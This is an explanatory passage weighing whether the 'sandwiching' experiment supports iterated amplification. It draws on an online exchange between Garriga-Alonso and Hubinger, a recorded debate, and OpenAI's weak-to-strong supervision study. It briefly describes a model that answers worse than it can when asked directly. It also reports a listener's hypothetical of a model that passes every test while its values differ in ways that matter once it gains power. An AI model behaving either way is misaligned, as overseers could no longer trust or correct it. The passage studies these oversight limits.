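In late 2025, Adrià Garriga-Alonso cited the sandwiching experiment in a comment on Hubinger's essay about why alignment remains unsolved. Garriga-Alonso argued that each aligned model can help people align a slightly more capable successor, which is the induction behind iterated amplification. Garriga-Alonso considered Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, proof that the starting point was sound, and offered the experiment as evidence for the induction step, saying it had "worked wonderfully" because people with a model's help had supervised a stronger, misaligned model. Garriga-Alonso concluded that most of the evidence pointed to iterated distillation and amplification working.

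The experiment supports much less than this. It supports one premise of the argument, that a person with a model's help can judge better than either alone. But the model was misaligned only in the sense that people could get better answers from it than it gave when asked directly. It was also both the assistant and the system under supervision, whereas the induction step requires a trusted model to help people oversee a different, more capable one. Most importantly, no successor was trained, so the experiment couldn't show whether a successor would have kept its predecessor's intent.

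Hubinger replied that having each model help align the next was the main hope and had a reasonable chance of working, but expected the gap between successive models to grow, making each step harder than the last. Another commenter disputed this, arguing that the gap is roughly constant on common measures of capability. Hubinger added that Anthropic still relied extensively on people to find alignment problems. Garriga-Alonso accepted this point, and acknowledged that a proper test of sandwiching would probably have to wait for superhuman models or use weak models to supervise somewhat stronger ones.

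The disagreement continued in *Will We Get Alignment by Default, with Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, a recorded debate where the opponent, Simon, argued that people may get only one chance and that current methods are too weak to scale. A listener added that a model could sincerely value kindness, pass every test and show nothing suspicious internally, yet understand kindness slightly differently from people. The difference might matter only once the model had enough power to act on it. Such a model would do well in a sandwiching experiment without hiding anything.

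Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained stronger models in the GPT-4 family on labels from weaker ones, in language tasks, chess and predicting human preferences. The stronger models consistently outperformed their weaker supervisors, but simple training on the weak labels fell well short of drawing out their full capabilities. This is evidence that imperfect supervision can bring out knowledge the supervisor lacks, but not that it can correct a model's intent.
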